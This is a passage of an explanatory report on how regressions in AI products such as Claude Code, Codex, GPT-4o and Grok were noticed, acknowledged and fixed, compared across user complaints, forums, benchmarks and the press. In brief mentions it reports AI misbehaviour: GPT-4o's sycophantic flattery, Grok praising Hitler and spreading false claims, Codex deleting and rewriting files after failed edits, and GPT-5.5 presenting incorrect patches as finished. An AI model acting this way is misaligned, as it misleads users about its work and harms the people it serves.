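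Anthropic staff tested the word limit for several weeks and saw no regression. Their small set of pre-release evaluations did not include the one on which scores later fell by 3%, and a drop of that size is hard to notice in ordinary use. Anthropic wrote the limit to restrain Opus 4.7 but also applied it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so it affected people who had not switched to the new model.

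## What happened when users complained and no clear cause was found?

The February decline in Laurenzo's Claude Code logs has no confirmed cause, and neither do several waves of complaints about OpenAI's products. OpenAI responded to most of the complaints and fixed some problems, but it never reported a change that would explain most of what users described. Nearly all of these cases remain suspected regressions.

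### The "lazy" GPT-4

In late 2023, people who asked ChatGPT for code often got a fragment and an instruction to fill in the rest themselves. One user got complete code by telling ChatGPT that they had no fingers. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy*, found complaints about the incomplete answers in many Reddit threads and on OpenAI's developer forum, along with speculation that the company had shortened the answers to save computing power.

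On 8 December (UTC), OpenAI (2023) posted from ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It said it had not updated the model since 11 November, 27 days earlier, and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional".

Many readers took the post to mean that the model had changed by itself. OpenAI then clarified that it was not suggesting this, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduced. It wrote that differences between models can be subtle and may affect only some prompts, so it "may take a long time for customers and employees to notice" them. This suggests that the 11 November version had the fault from its first day, though OpenAI did not say so outright. OpenAI's denial covered only the model. ChatGPT's system prompt, servers or application could have changed during those four weeks, and the posts did not mention them.

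The 27-day figure is right only if the fault arrived with that update, and some of the complaints were older. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* described months of complaints that continued after OpenAI moved to GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version. It also cited coding benchmarks on which Turbo solved fewer problems than the original and often needed a second attempt. One hypothesis was that OpenAI had distilled the model, that is, trained a cheaper model to imitate a larger one, and that the new model had lost some memorised solutions. If so, some users were describing a real difference between the two models, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not changed the newer one since its release.

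Rob Lynch, a developer, suggested that ChatGPT had learned from people to slow down before the holidays. He posted on X that it wrote shorter answers when given a date in December than when given one in May, as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*. Such a result could show that the date affects the length of an answer, but not that it caused the complaints, some of which had started long before December. If the holidays had been the cause, ChatGPT should also have recovered by itself in January, but on 4 February 2024 Altman was still joking about its slow start on its New Year's resolutions.

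In the same post, Altman announced an update and said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". The post came 85 days after the November version and 58 days after OpenAI had acknowledged the complaints. OpenAI did not answer Nagpaul's request for comment. Its only general explanation was that training is less predictable than outsiders suppose, and that two runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, how often they refuse, and test scores. That explains how a lazy model could arise, but not which of OpenAI's decisions produced this one or how it passed the offline evaluations and A/B tests that the company said it ran on every new model.

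### The prime numbers of 2023

ChatGPT's users had already argued that summer about whether GPT-4 had gotten worse after OpenAI moved it from its March version to its June one. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the two versions and published a result that people still cite as proof that it had. According to Nagpaul, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from about 97% to under 3% in three months.

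The score of under 3% is much better evidence of changed behaviour than of lost ability. Whether a number is prime is a yes-or-no question, so a model that had lost this ability and was guessing would still be right about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the March version nearly always gave one answer, the June version nearly always gave the other, and the first answer was correct for most of the numbers tested. If so, neither version was much good at identifying primes, and a test with the opposite mix of numbers would have shown a large improvement.

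The study did establish that a product could behave very differently after three months under the same name, which mattered to customers. OpenAI responded to that summer's complaints by keeping the March version available until at least the summer of 2024, The Decoder reported. Customers could therefore put the same question to both versions, which ChatGPT's ordinary users could not do during the "lazy" episode.

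### A week of searching in Codex

In October 2025, OpenAI made its most thorough attempt to explain a wave of complaints. Its coding agent, Codex, had received a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September, and over the following weeks a growing number of people said publicly that Codex was performing worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), by Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, who leads Codex, reports that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics showed a problem at first, but that the team did not understand the complaints and thought them worth the full-time attention of some of its best engineers.

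The team announced its plan on Friday 24 October, 39 days after the model's release. By the next day it had shipped an improved feedback command, which let engineers trace a bad conversation to the machine that had produced it. All OpenAI employees had to switch to the setup that outside customers used. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on for only some users, and began removing 80 more. They were soon triaging over 100 reports a day. From Monday to Friday a small squad worked only on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one.

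| Where the team looked | What it found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Older server hardware | Slightly worse results in evaluations | Took the hardware out of service |
| Compaction, in which Codex summarises a long conversation and starts again from the summary | Results got worse with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it | Stopped it from summarising summaries; added a warning |
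| File editing | After a failed edit the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which is risky if something interrupts it | Planned limits on such sequences |
| Slow tasks | No general slowdown, but the model kept retrying some tasks with longer time limits | Planned to improve later models |
| Choice of tokens | A bug made some answers switch language in mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions | Prepared a fix for the following days |
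| Requests to the model | Two extra line breaks around the description of the tools, with no effect on results | – |

Tibo concluded that no "conclusive large issue" was behind a steady decline. He blamed a combination of small faults and changes in how people used Codex. The team had also evaluated every version of the program since 0.40 and two months of prompt changes, and none of them explained the reports.

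A team with full access to the logs searched for a large fault for a week and did not find one, which is decent but not conclusive evidence that none existed. The evaluations that cleared the prompt changes were of the same general kind that had missed Claude's serving faults two months earlier. Removing 60 flags at the start may also have fixed a problem without revealing which flag had caused it. The team searched for causes partly by modelling which conditions were associated with lower user retention from hour to hour, and retention is an indirect measure of quality, as OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o.

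The language bug shows why complaints can be accurate even when an investigation finds nothing large. It affected just under 0.25% of sessions, or nearly 2,500 in every million, and in those sessions an English answer might turn into Korean halfway through. Most other users saw nothing wrong, as with Claude's serving faults.

Compaction is harder to classify. OpenAI built the feature, and its summaries made long sessions worse, so this was partly an update regression. But customers had also started connecting Codex to more outside tools. Tibo reported that the number of tokens in a typical session had barely changed while the share of sessions that needed compaction had grown, and he did not explain how both could be true. The descriptions of the added tools may have been filling the context window. If so, some customers had made their own agent worse without noticing, and their complaints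 would have looked the same as everyone else's.

### GPT-5.5: two repairs and no explanation

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and complaints about it in Codex began to accumulate well before the model was a month old. On 15 May Sottiaux wrote on X that the team knew of reports that it was "performing worse for some users". He had nothing conclusive and said that systems were healthy. According to the copy of OpenAI's status log in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), the company began investigating at 16:11 UTC that day and applied a mitigation at 00:35 UTC on 16 May, a little over eight hours later. It declared a full recovery at 00:15 UTC on 17 May. (Pingoru's own summary gives that last time as both the start and the end of the incident, so anyone who copied only the summary would record a fault that lasted no time at all.)

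Before the team had reported any finding, Altman (2026) quoted Sottiaux's post and praised the team for taking such reports seriously, even when it turned out that the user had "got used to the current level of magic". The next day Sottiaux announced that the team had "found and fixed two issues" that could explain a degradation over roughly the previous 48 hours. He promised to reset customers' usage limits and confirmed about six hours later that the service was stable.

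If the 48-hour figure is right, the faults went live around 14 May and OpenAI acknowledged the reports about a day later. That is very quick for a fault in a coding agent, but nobody outside the company can check the timing. Editor J (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, points out that no postmortem followed and that OpenAI did not say whether the two issues lay in the infrastructure, the routing or the system prompt. OpenAI also did not publish how many customers the issues had affected. Sottiaux wrote only that they "could" explain the decline, so people who had been unhappy since early May could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed their problem or a different one.

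### A rerun of 21 tasks

On 18 May an outsider, Stet, tried to measure the decline. *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) retested GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort, on 21 programming tasks from an open-source project that the model had already attempted on 5 May.

| Measure | 5 May | 18 May |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, judged by running tests | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Solutions matching the intent of the human programmer's | 14 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
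| Solutions that an AI reviewer accepted | 8 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Average score in code review, out of 4 | 2.70 | 2.86 |
| Average time per task | 558 seconds | 611 seconds |

Stet called the first three lines a real regression in direction, though not a broad collapse. The data are too weak to support even that claim. On the second measure, solutions to six tasks changed status, four for the worse and two for the better. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, four or more would have been for the worse about one time in three. The first measure differed by only one task, and the average review score rose.

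Stet's 21 tasks were far too few to reliably detect a modest decline. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% of tasks solved to 85%, two independent runs would need nearly 700 tasks each. At Stet's cost of about $6.50 a task, that is roughly $4,500 a run. Repeating the same tasks, as Stet did, reduces the number needed somewhat, but nowhere near to 21.

The timing is a worse problem than the size. The first run took place about nine days before the fault that Sottiaux described, and the second two days after OpenAI announced its repair, so even a perfect comparison of those two dates would have missed the fault. At most, the rerun could have shown whether something else was still wrong after the repair, but it was too small for that.

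### Complaints after the repair

According to aiscroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints* (2026), threads with titles such as "Nerfed Nerfed Nerfed" (gaming slang for "weakened") filled the Codex forum on Reddit on 21 and 22 May, less than a week after the repair. Users reported that Codex repeated the same wrong edits, invented file paths and wrote worse code than it had a week earlier. At the same time, some but not all ChatGPT Pro subscribers had lost one of the settings that control how long the model thinks, which gave people a visible change to blame.

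The thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* on OpenAI's developer forum shows how hard it is to tell from user complaints whether a fix has worked. A user who worked on mobile apps reported that GPT-5.5 had stopped following instructions and presented incorrect patches as finished, but admitted having no solid evidence. Others agreed, and several said it felt like GPT-5.3. A staff member replied that a recent fix had addressed the issue. One participant asked when, since there had been no new release of the command-line program. Others wrote that nothing had improved, and staff asked them to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send the session ID. Later, one user thanked the team for the fix and said Codex was "flying faster than ever", but another replied that speed had never been the problem.

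The user who had started the thread eventually gave GPT-5.5's work to Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 called the code superficial, then solved problems that GPT-5.5 had struggled with for days. The user took this as confirmation that GPT-5.5 had declined. It is good evidence that Opus 4.8 was better at those tasks, but it doesn't show a decline, because a stronger model would have found the same flaws in GPT-5.5's work on the day GPT-5.5 came out. The people who went back to GPT-5.4 and found it more reliable had a slightly better argument, because they had previously thought GPT-5.4 was the worse model.

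In early June another user wrote, in *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, that the problems had "started this week". The user said the model reasoned for less time, consulted fewer sources and repeated itself in long documents. Someone else replied that they had seen no drop and asked which model the user meant, because the Codex app offered five with names beginning with GPT-5. The complaint included no model name or example, so even an engineer inclined to believe it would not have known where to start investigating.

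The complaints of August and September often concerned routing, the step that decides which model answers a request. In September, a user started the thread *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems* to report that answers had suddenly become much worse and arrived almost instantly. The user also mentioned reports from GPT-5.6 users who had inspected the data attached to their requests and believed that a smaller model had replied. The user called the change "immediate, substantial, reproducible" but conceded that they could not independently verify OpenAI's routing on their own account.

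Users had similar suspicions about GPT-6 Astra within days of its launch. On 15 September, the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji (快科技) reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) that early amazement had given way to complaints about *jiangzhi*, a popular term for a model that has lost intelligence. Users writing in Chinese seemed to be affected most, and many said that ChatGPT had sent them to a weaker model. Users abroad complained more about failed connections. The outlet blamed a shortage of computing power but said OpenAI might be restricting the model deliberately.

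OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT and Codex that day, and some users said it reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. 快科技 described the release as the start of a fix but quoted no OpenAI statement, so that description may be its own inference.

Users had also built a web page that tests a model with three challenges. Language models asked for random numbers tend to favour some over others, and the pattern differs between models, so the page compares the answers with the known patterns of GPT models to guess which one replied. This is more sensible than asking a chatbot what it is, and it could in principle catch a request that had gone to the wrong model, but it would not show that the right model was thinking less than before. 快科技 gave no figure for how often the page is wrong, which matters when thousands of worried people run it in the same week.

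### Do users become harder to please?

There is now good evidence for a version of the hypothesis in Altman's remark about magic. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. They kept only the votes on pairs of models that could not have been retrained, either because the company had published them as fixed, dated versions or because their weights were public. That left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

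When the same two models were compared, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both years, and the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet throughout 2024, the better model in a pair won the same proportion of the votes that picked a winner.

The researchers explain this with a threshold for what visitors find acceptable. Suppose a visitor would rate two answers 6 and 5 out of 10 and accepts anything above 5.5. The visitor votes for the first answer. A year later, after seeing better models, the same visitor accepts nothing below 6.5 and votes "both are bad", although the first answer is still better. A visitor who had started reading more closely and noticing more mistakes could vote the same way, so it is impossible to tell from the votes which change occurred.

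Chen and colleagues then ruled out several other explanations. The rise was the same or larger when they followed individual voters, so a change in who used the site cannot account for it. They identified voters by network address, which sometimes groups the people in one office together. The rise remained after they controlled for the prompts' language and difficulty, and it appeared while the site's layout stayed the same as well as across layout changes. People who first voted in 2024 were stricter from their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period as at the beginning.

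At 1.71 points a month, rising standards would have increased the share of rejected answers by about a point and a half between GPT-4's update of 11 November 2023 and OpenAI's acknowledgement. A change that slow can't easily turn a contented forum into an angry one within a few weeks. Rising standards are a good explanation for why complaints never stop, but they don't explain sudden surges well. The votes also concern chat answers up to 2024, and people may adjust to coding agents at a different rate.

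The researchers also found a way to remove most of the drift. Voters became stricter towards all the models together, so subtracting the trend in other models' results from the results of the model under study cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. A provider could do something similar by keeping an old version running and asking users to rate it alongside the new one. If ratings fall for both, the users have changed, while a fall for only the new version points to a fault in it.

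### How the background hides a real fault

Users routinely complain about AI products. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products between October 2022 and December 2025. Among posts that discussed a single product, a language model classified 38% as negative, 20% as positive and the rest as neutral. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025.

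About 250,000 of the posts mentioned OpenAI or its models, which is more than 200 a day. If 38% of those were negative too, the company would have faced around 80 critical posts on an ordinary day in these forums alone. Suppose the number typically varies by 20 in either direction. A fault that adds 200 complaints a day would be obvious by the first evening, but one that adds 10 would be lost in the normal variation on any single day. Averaging over 16 days shrinks that variation from 20 to 5, and only then do the 10 extra complaints stand clearly above it. The numbers for variation and faults are invented, but the resulting delays are about the right length, from hours for a chatbot behaving outrageously to weeks for a subtle fault in a few percent of requests.

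In practice, detecting a fault from complaints takes longer because the background level of complaints varies. It varies most when new models are released, which is also when providers often introduce faults. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts before and after each release and found that the share of negative posts sometimes changed a lot, rising by 16 percentage points after DeepSeek's R1. A company that sees complaints jump in launch week cannot easily tell whether the cause is a broken server, disappointment with the new model, or people missing the old one.

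General sentiment is no guide to faults either. The share of negative sentiment about Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, even though serving faults caused bad answers in August and September 2025. Enthusiasm for Claude Code probably outweighed the faults.

Repeated complaints also affect how people interpret new ones. Staff who have investigated several waves of complaints and found nothing come to expect nothing, as Anthropic's did in 2024. Users who have seen a company eventually admit a fault come to suspect a deliberate downgrade whenever the model seems to perform badly. Wrongly dismissing a complaint can do more harm than investigating one and finding no major fault. OpenAI's investigation in October 2025 occupied a few engineers for a week and found no large fault, but they fixed several small ones. When staff wrongly dismiss a complaint, the fault remains until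 a later wave of complaints is large enough to make them look again.

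## How do the delays compare, and which channels carried the warnings?

The table lists seventeen cases by date, with the channel that carried each report or statement. Two were not discussed earlier, both from Claude Code in January 2026: a harness change that Anthropic reversed after two days, and a memory leak, in which a program takes up more and more of the computer's memory. "Unknown" means that outsiders have no firm date or cause. Clock times are Pacific.

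| Case | Layer changed | Live | First public report | Acknowledgement | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lazy" GPT-4 (suspected) | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps 11 Nov 2023 | Unknown | 8 Dec 2023, X | 4 Feb 2024 |
| Grok, sources on Musk | System prompt | Unknown | 23 Feb 2025, X | 23 Feb, X | About 23 Feb |
| GPT-4o, milder flattery (suspected) | Unknown | 27 March 2025 | 18 April, X | 25 April, X | None |
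| GPT-4o, extreme flattery | Model | 24 April 2025 | 25 April, X | 25 April, X | 28–29 April |
| Grok, South Africa | System prompt | 14 May 2025, 3:15 a.m. | 14 May, 10:29 a.m., X | 15 May, 6:08 p.m., X | 14 May, within hours |
| Grok, rightward tilt | System prompt | About 6 July 2025 | 6 July, news site | Unknown | 8 July |
| Grok, praise of Hitler | Code that assembles the prompt | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. | 8 July, X | 8 July, about 4 p.m., X | 8 July, 3:13 p.m. |
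| Claude, misrouted requests | Servers | 5 Aug 2025 | Unknown | 8 Sept, status page | 4 Sept, complete by 18 Sept |
| Claude, stray characters (Opus 4.1) | Servers | 25 Aug 2025 | Unknown | 29 Aug, status page | 28 Aug |
| Claude, compiler bug (Haiku 3.5) | Servers | 26 Aug 2025 | Unknown | 8 Sept, status page | 4 Sept |
| Codex, autumn 2025 (mostly suspected) | Several | Unknown | Unknown | 24 Oct 2025, channel unknown | From late October, in part |
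| Claude Code, January harness fault | Harness | 26 Jan 2026 | Unknown | Late January, Hacker News | 28 Jan |
| Claude Code, memory leak | Harness | Unknown | Unknown | 31 Jan 2026, status page | 31 Jan |
| Claude Code, lower default effort | Harness | 4 March 2026 | Unknown | 6 April, GitHub | 7 April |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Harness | 26 March 2026 | Unknown | 23 April, company blog | 10 April |
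| Claude Code, word limit | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | Unknown | 23 April, company blog | 20 April |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | About 14 May 2026 | Unknown | 15 May, X | 16 May |

Only five rows contain both the date of the change and the date of the first public report, so outsiders can compare only five delays. Four are about a day or less: seven hours for Grok in May, under a day for each of its July faults, and a day for GPT-4o's extreme flattery. The first public report of GPT-4o's milder flattery came after 22 days. For the faults in Claude and Claude Code, outsiders know how long each one lasted but not who described it first.

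The time from change to fix is known for more cases, and more conspicuous faults tended to be fixed sooner. Grok's most blatant faults lasted hours, and GPT-4o's new personality, which reached everyone, lasted about five days. Claude's misrouting affected some requests and lasted 30 days, and Claude Code's lost reasoning affected some sessions and lasted 15. But several less conspicuous faults also ended quickly. Anthropic removed the stray characters from Opus 4.1 in three days, reversed the January harness change in two and dropped the word limit in four.

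OpenAI also acknowledged the complaints before the repair in all four cases where it made one, while in six of its eight cases Anthropic made a statement only after the fix, by as much as 13 days. Anthropic's customers usually got a fuller explanation in the end, but in those six cases they had no official word of the fault while it was live.

### Why some faults took longer

Two versions of GPT-4o provide the best evidence that a fault's distance from normal behaviour affects how quickly people notice it. Both versions flattered people, were released to ChatGPT users generally, and drew complaints on X. The earliest dated complaint about the extreme version came within a day, while the earliest about the milder March version came after 22 days. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has confirmed a fault in the March version and an earlier complaint may exist.

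Claude's misrouting bug comes closest to an experiment on how the share of requests affected influences the delay, because the bug stayed the same while that share grew. For more than three weeks it affected very few requests. Complaints jumped on the day it began to affect many more, and Anthropic had a fix six days later. Still, a large share does not guarantee a quick fix. Most Claude Code users stayed on the lower default effort for the 34 days it lasted, though in that case the company was reconsidering a decision rather than looking for a bug.

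Making a model's replies public seems to speed up detection less than one might expect. ChatGPT's conversations are private, but users published their own, and its extreme flattery became public within a day. Anyone can read Grok's replies, yet a separate, unexplained shift in its answers about Musk could have gone unreported for as long as six weeks before a journalist noticed it on 13 April 2025. The table does not include that shift.

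Providers that already suspected something found faults faster. The word limit lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, a drop few users could have noticed with confidence. It lasted only four days because Anthropic's engineers were already investigating complaints. OpenAI acknowledged the GPT-5.5 reports about a day after the faults apparently began. Seven months earlier, at the end of the Codex investigation, Tibo had announced a permanent team to work on the agent's performance in real use. That may have helped, but the faults could equally have been easy to spot.

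About 18 cases are not enough to determine which explanation matters most. The blatant public faults are all Grok's, and the faults that hit only some requests are nearly all Anthropic's, so the effects of severity, visibility and company can't be separated. The rows are also not independent, since Claude's three serving faults overlapped and Anthropic worked on them in the same few weeks. The number of rows depends on how much each company discloses. Anthropic has eight partly because it dated its faults one by one, while the two issues OpenAI fixed in May 2026 share a row because OpenAI never described them.

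### Users as auditors

Well before these cases, researchers had described users finding faults that companies missed. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues studied people who discovered harmful behaviour in software during ordinary use. Twitter users, for instance, noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces, although the company had tested it for bias. In another case, a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

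Shen and colleagues argue that users bring situations and backgrounds that testers did not think of. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) builds on that work and cites later behavioural studies of how users, alone and together, find harms that expert-led audits miss.

Shen and colleagues divide such an audit into four phases: somebody notices a problem, others become aware of it, people propose and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes it. The audit of Grok's South Africa replies went through all four phases in a day. Many of the complaints about Codex never got past the second.

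The difference comes mostly from how easily people could test for a fault. Anyone who suspected that Twitter's cropping was biased could upload two photographs and look at the result. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has become worse needs the old version for comparison, and the provider has usually replaced it. The faults in the bias cases were also present whenever someone looked, whereas Claude's serving faults came and went, so two users' honest tests could contradict each other. Claude Code's session logs were valuable because they preserved the old behaviour.

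### X and Reddit

Five of the six dated first reports appeared on X. A post takes a minute to write, and a screenshot shows the problem without explanation. Staff at the companies also read the site, which is how a complaint about "yes-man" answers got a reply from OpenAI's chief executive the same day.

Posts are much less useful to an engineer who has to find the cause. Rahimzadeh and colleagues extracted 505,000 mentions of AI providers and models from Reddit posts, including mentions that weren't complaints. Only 7.6% identified the model completely, down to its generation and size, and 41.5% named only the company. A complaint that names only the company is of little help when the fault affects one model on one type of server.

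Reddit is also an incomplete archive. Of the 849,603 posts the researchers collected, about 181,000 (roughly one in five) had been removed or deleted. Some of the unknown first reports in the table may have been among them.

Votes are no better for dating a fault. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported a poll asking Android Authority's readers whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. More than 1,200 people voted and over 60% said yes, or just under 65% after excluding those who don't use Gemini. But readers chose whether to vote, and the site had already published a story on Reddit threads calling Gemini "dumber". The result shows that the belief is common among those who voted. The poll doesn't date any change and comes with no confirmed cause, so this too is only a suspected regression.

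A slow trend could produce some of those votes even without a fault. In the Reddit data, the share of negative posts about Google rose by about a tenth of a percentage point a week, or five points a year, until late 2025.

### Hacker News, developer forums and GitHub

Programmers' forums get fewer complaints, but the questions are better because readers know how such services work. Company staff sometimes reply there, and Anthropic made its first known statement about the January harness fault in a Hacker News discussion. Outside readers can't inspect the servers, so Hacker News theories about Claude in 2025 remained guesses.

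GitHub works best as a warning channel when a fault has a version number and a symptom anyone can reproduce. Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026) records such a case. Users can measure a memory leak on their own machines, so they don't have to argue about whether the model seems less intelligent. At 20:18 UTC on 31 January, the company announced that it had identified the problem and linked to a GitHub issue. It had a fix in place 23 minutes later and closed the incident at 21:06. The notice doesn't date the first complaint, so those 48 minutes don't include the time between that complaint and the announcement.

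Laurenzo's audit, also filed as a GitHub issue, had far more data and concerned a fault that was much harder to establish. Cherny replied after four days, and bcherny copied the reply to Hacker News to get more input. The most useful evidence, the five conversations that staff could look up, then came from that forum. The GitHub issue stayed closed, and a company controls the issue tracker for its own product.

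### Feedback inside the product

Unlike a public complaint, a report sent from inside a product can identify the session it came from. In its April 2026 postmortem, Anthropic credited people who had used the /feedback command, or had posted specific, reproducible examples online, with allowing it to find and fix the faults. The evidence supports that credit. People had argued publicly for weeks about whether users had chosen the wrong settings, but staff needed only hours to confirm that the five conversations had run at high effort.

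After OpenAI redesigned Codex's feedback command in October 2025, users could mark results as good as well as bad, and engineers could connect each report to the hardware that had handled the conversation. Engineers can use the good and bad reports together to compare rates of bad reports between groups of servers, whereas complaint counts alone can't show whether one group is worse or just busier.

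The comparison needs many reports, and Tibo listed a higher volume of feedback among the goals. Suppose that 5% of reports come from older hardware, and that users mark 10% of results as bad on normal machines and 15% on the older ones. Out of 1,000 reports, the older hardware would supply 50, with seven or eight bad results where five would be normal. Chance often produces a gap that size. Out of 10,000 reports, it would supply 500, with 75 bad results against an expected 50, which chance would almost never produce. (These figures are invented.)

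Reporting also takes effort just after a tool has wasted someone's time. The user who supplied the five conversations called reopening old sessions to get their feedback numbers "an absolute chore". Another asked how much code a report attached. Outsiders cannot see this channel, so some first reports in the table may be unknown because a customer sent them privately.

### Status pages

Anthropic made its earliest statements about all three serving faults of 2025 on status pages. Status page entries have exact times, remain in one place and reach the businesses that subscribe to them. But providers designed these pages for outages, which monitoring detects in minutes. A company posts an entry about a quality fault only after it is convinced the fault exists.

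Customers affected by the misrouting bug first read about it in a notice that already called it resolved. In that notice, Anthropic thanked the community for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs, so users had warned the company well before it officially told them anything.

### Daily benchmarks run by outsiders

Some outsiders have tried to replace complaints with regular tests. MarginLab runs SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming tasks, through Claude Code every day and publishes the results. In late January 2026, the Hacker News user qwesr123 wrote in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month.

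Thariq Shihipar replied in the discussion for the Claude Code team and thanked people for reporting the problem. He said a fault in the harness had gone live on 26 January and the company had rolled it back on 28 January, as soon as it found it. The figures don't support the conclusion that the tracker caught this fault. A two-day fault would have had to cut the pass rate by about 60 points on both days to lower a 30-day average by four points. Something else must have caused most of the drop, or it was partly chance. A tracker that compares results every day, week and month has many opportunities to find a "significant" change by luck.

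Shihipar did not say whether users, staff or the tracker found the fault first. The harness had a confirmed, short-lived regression, and a separate decline in a benchmark score remains unexplained.

The main objection in the discussion was the small sample size. MarginLab ran 50 tasks a day. A co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same type, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. The tracker's operator agreed that daily results were not very useful but said weekly ones were more sensitive. The operator also said that running 50 tasks a day cost $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, the recommended testing would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

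*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's later thresholds: a change has to exceed about 13.8 points to count as significant on 50 tasks, 4.8 points on 350 and 2.3 points on 1,400. Applied to the known faults, these limits are severe:

- A four-point decline would need roughly ten days of runs to have an even chance of crossing the threshold, and about twice that for an 80% chance.
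- A two-day fault such as January's would have to lower the score by about ten points.
- The word limit, live for four days, would have needed a drop of about seven points, more than twice what Anthropic later measured on its own evaluation.

Even a much larger tracker might have missed the lost reasoning of March 2026, because benchmark tasks usually run without long pauses.

Commenters also objected that a test at the same hour every day would miss a decline at busy times. A provider that recognised the tracker's account could also give its requests special treatment, though nobody showed that Anthropic had. One commenter suggested running the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 alongside Opus, the model under test. If Anthropic were secretly substituting the cheaper model on some days, Opus's score should drop abruptly to Sonnet's level. The published scores fluctuated without such drops, which the commenter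 took as evidence against substitution.

Detecting that a model has changed is much cheaper than measuring whether it has become worse. Chauvin and colleagues report that their hourly one-token method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a method using questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark. The one-token method scored 0.915 at telling changed models from unchanged ones and the MMLU method scored 0.878, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though their margins of error overlap.

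*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) has the same aim for a user with no special access, and detects changes by testing whether the model's parameters are still the same. An outsider could use such a test to decide when a large benchmark run is worth the cost, but it would not detect harness faults.

### Journalists

Journalists wrote the earliest dated reports of two of Grok's faults, helped by its replies being public. In the other cases, journalists picked up the problems after users did. On 30 April 2025, Willison wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about GPT-4o's flattery, which users had been posting about for days.

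Official explanations often followed press coverage. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) includes xAI's account of the unauthorised change as an update, because the company commented only after publication. In April 2026, according to Fortune, Anthropic said it had announced two of its Claude Code changes in the public changelog, and then published a full engineering account.

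The sequence does not prove that the coverage caused the explanations. Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March, and it needed to find the faults before it could describe them. But journalists can set a deadline for a response, and a company that gives an incomplete answer has to account for the published quotation later. Journalists also cover dramatic failures sooner than subtle ones. A bot praising Hitler is a story within the hour, while a coding agent that rereads fewer files becomes one only when enough customers are angry.

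### Legislators, regulators and incident databases

Members of Congress wrote to xAI 13 days after the company switched off the Hitler-praising bot. The footnotes in their letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, cite two posts on X, one from Grok's account and one from xAI's. The legislators were working from the same public material as everyone else and could not shorten the delay. But they could press for information that users could not get, such as which of the checks promised in May xAI had put in place.

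Formal incident-reporting rules played no visible part in any of the seventeen cases. Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing reporting duties as narrow. The EU's AI Act requires companies with high-risk systems and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. California's law covers a handful of frontier developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's law is similarly narrow and takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

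A coding agent that forgets its instructions falls well outside such rules. The companies' explanations mention no report to a regulator, though they could have filed one confidentially, since none of these laws requires publication. The deadlines would also have done little for the fastest cases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gives the EU's deadlines as between two and 15 days, and xAI had dealt with most of Grok's faults by then. In the slow cases, a deadline cannot help until somebody at the company knows about the problem.

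Public incident databases collect cases after the press has found them. OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025), for example, is an entry in a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news sources. It is dated 15 May, one day after the fault.

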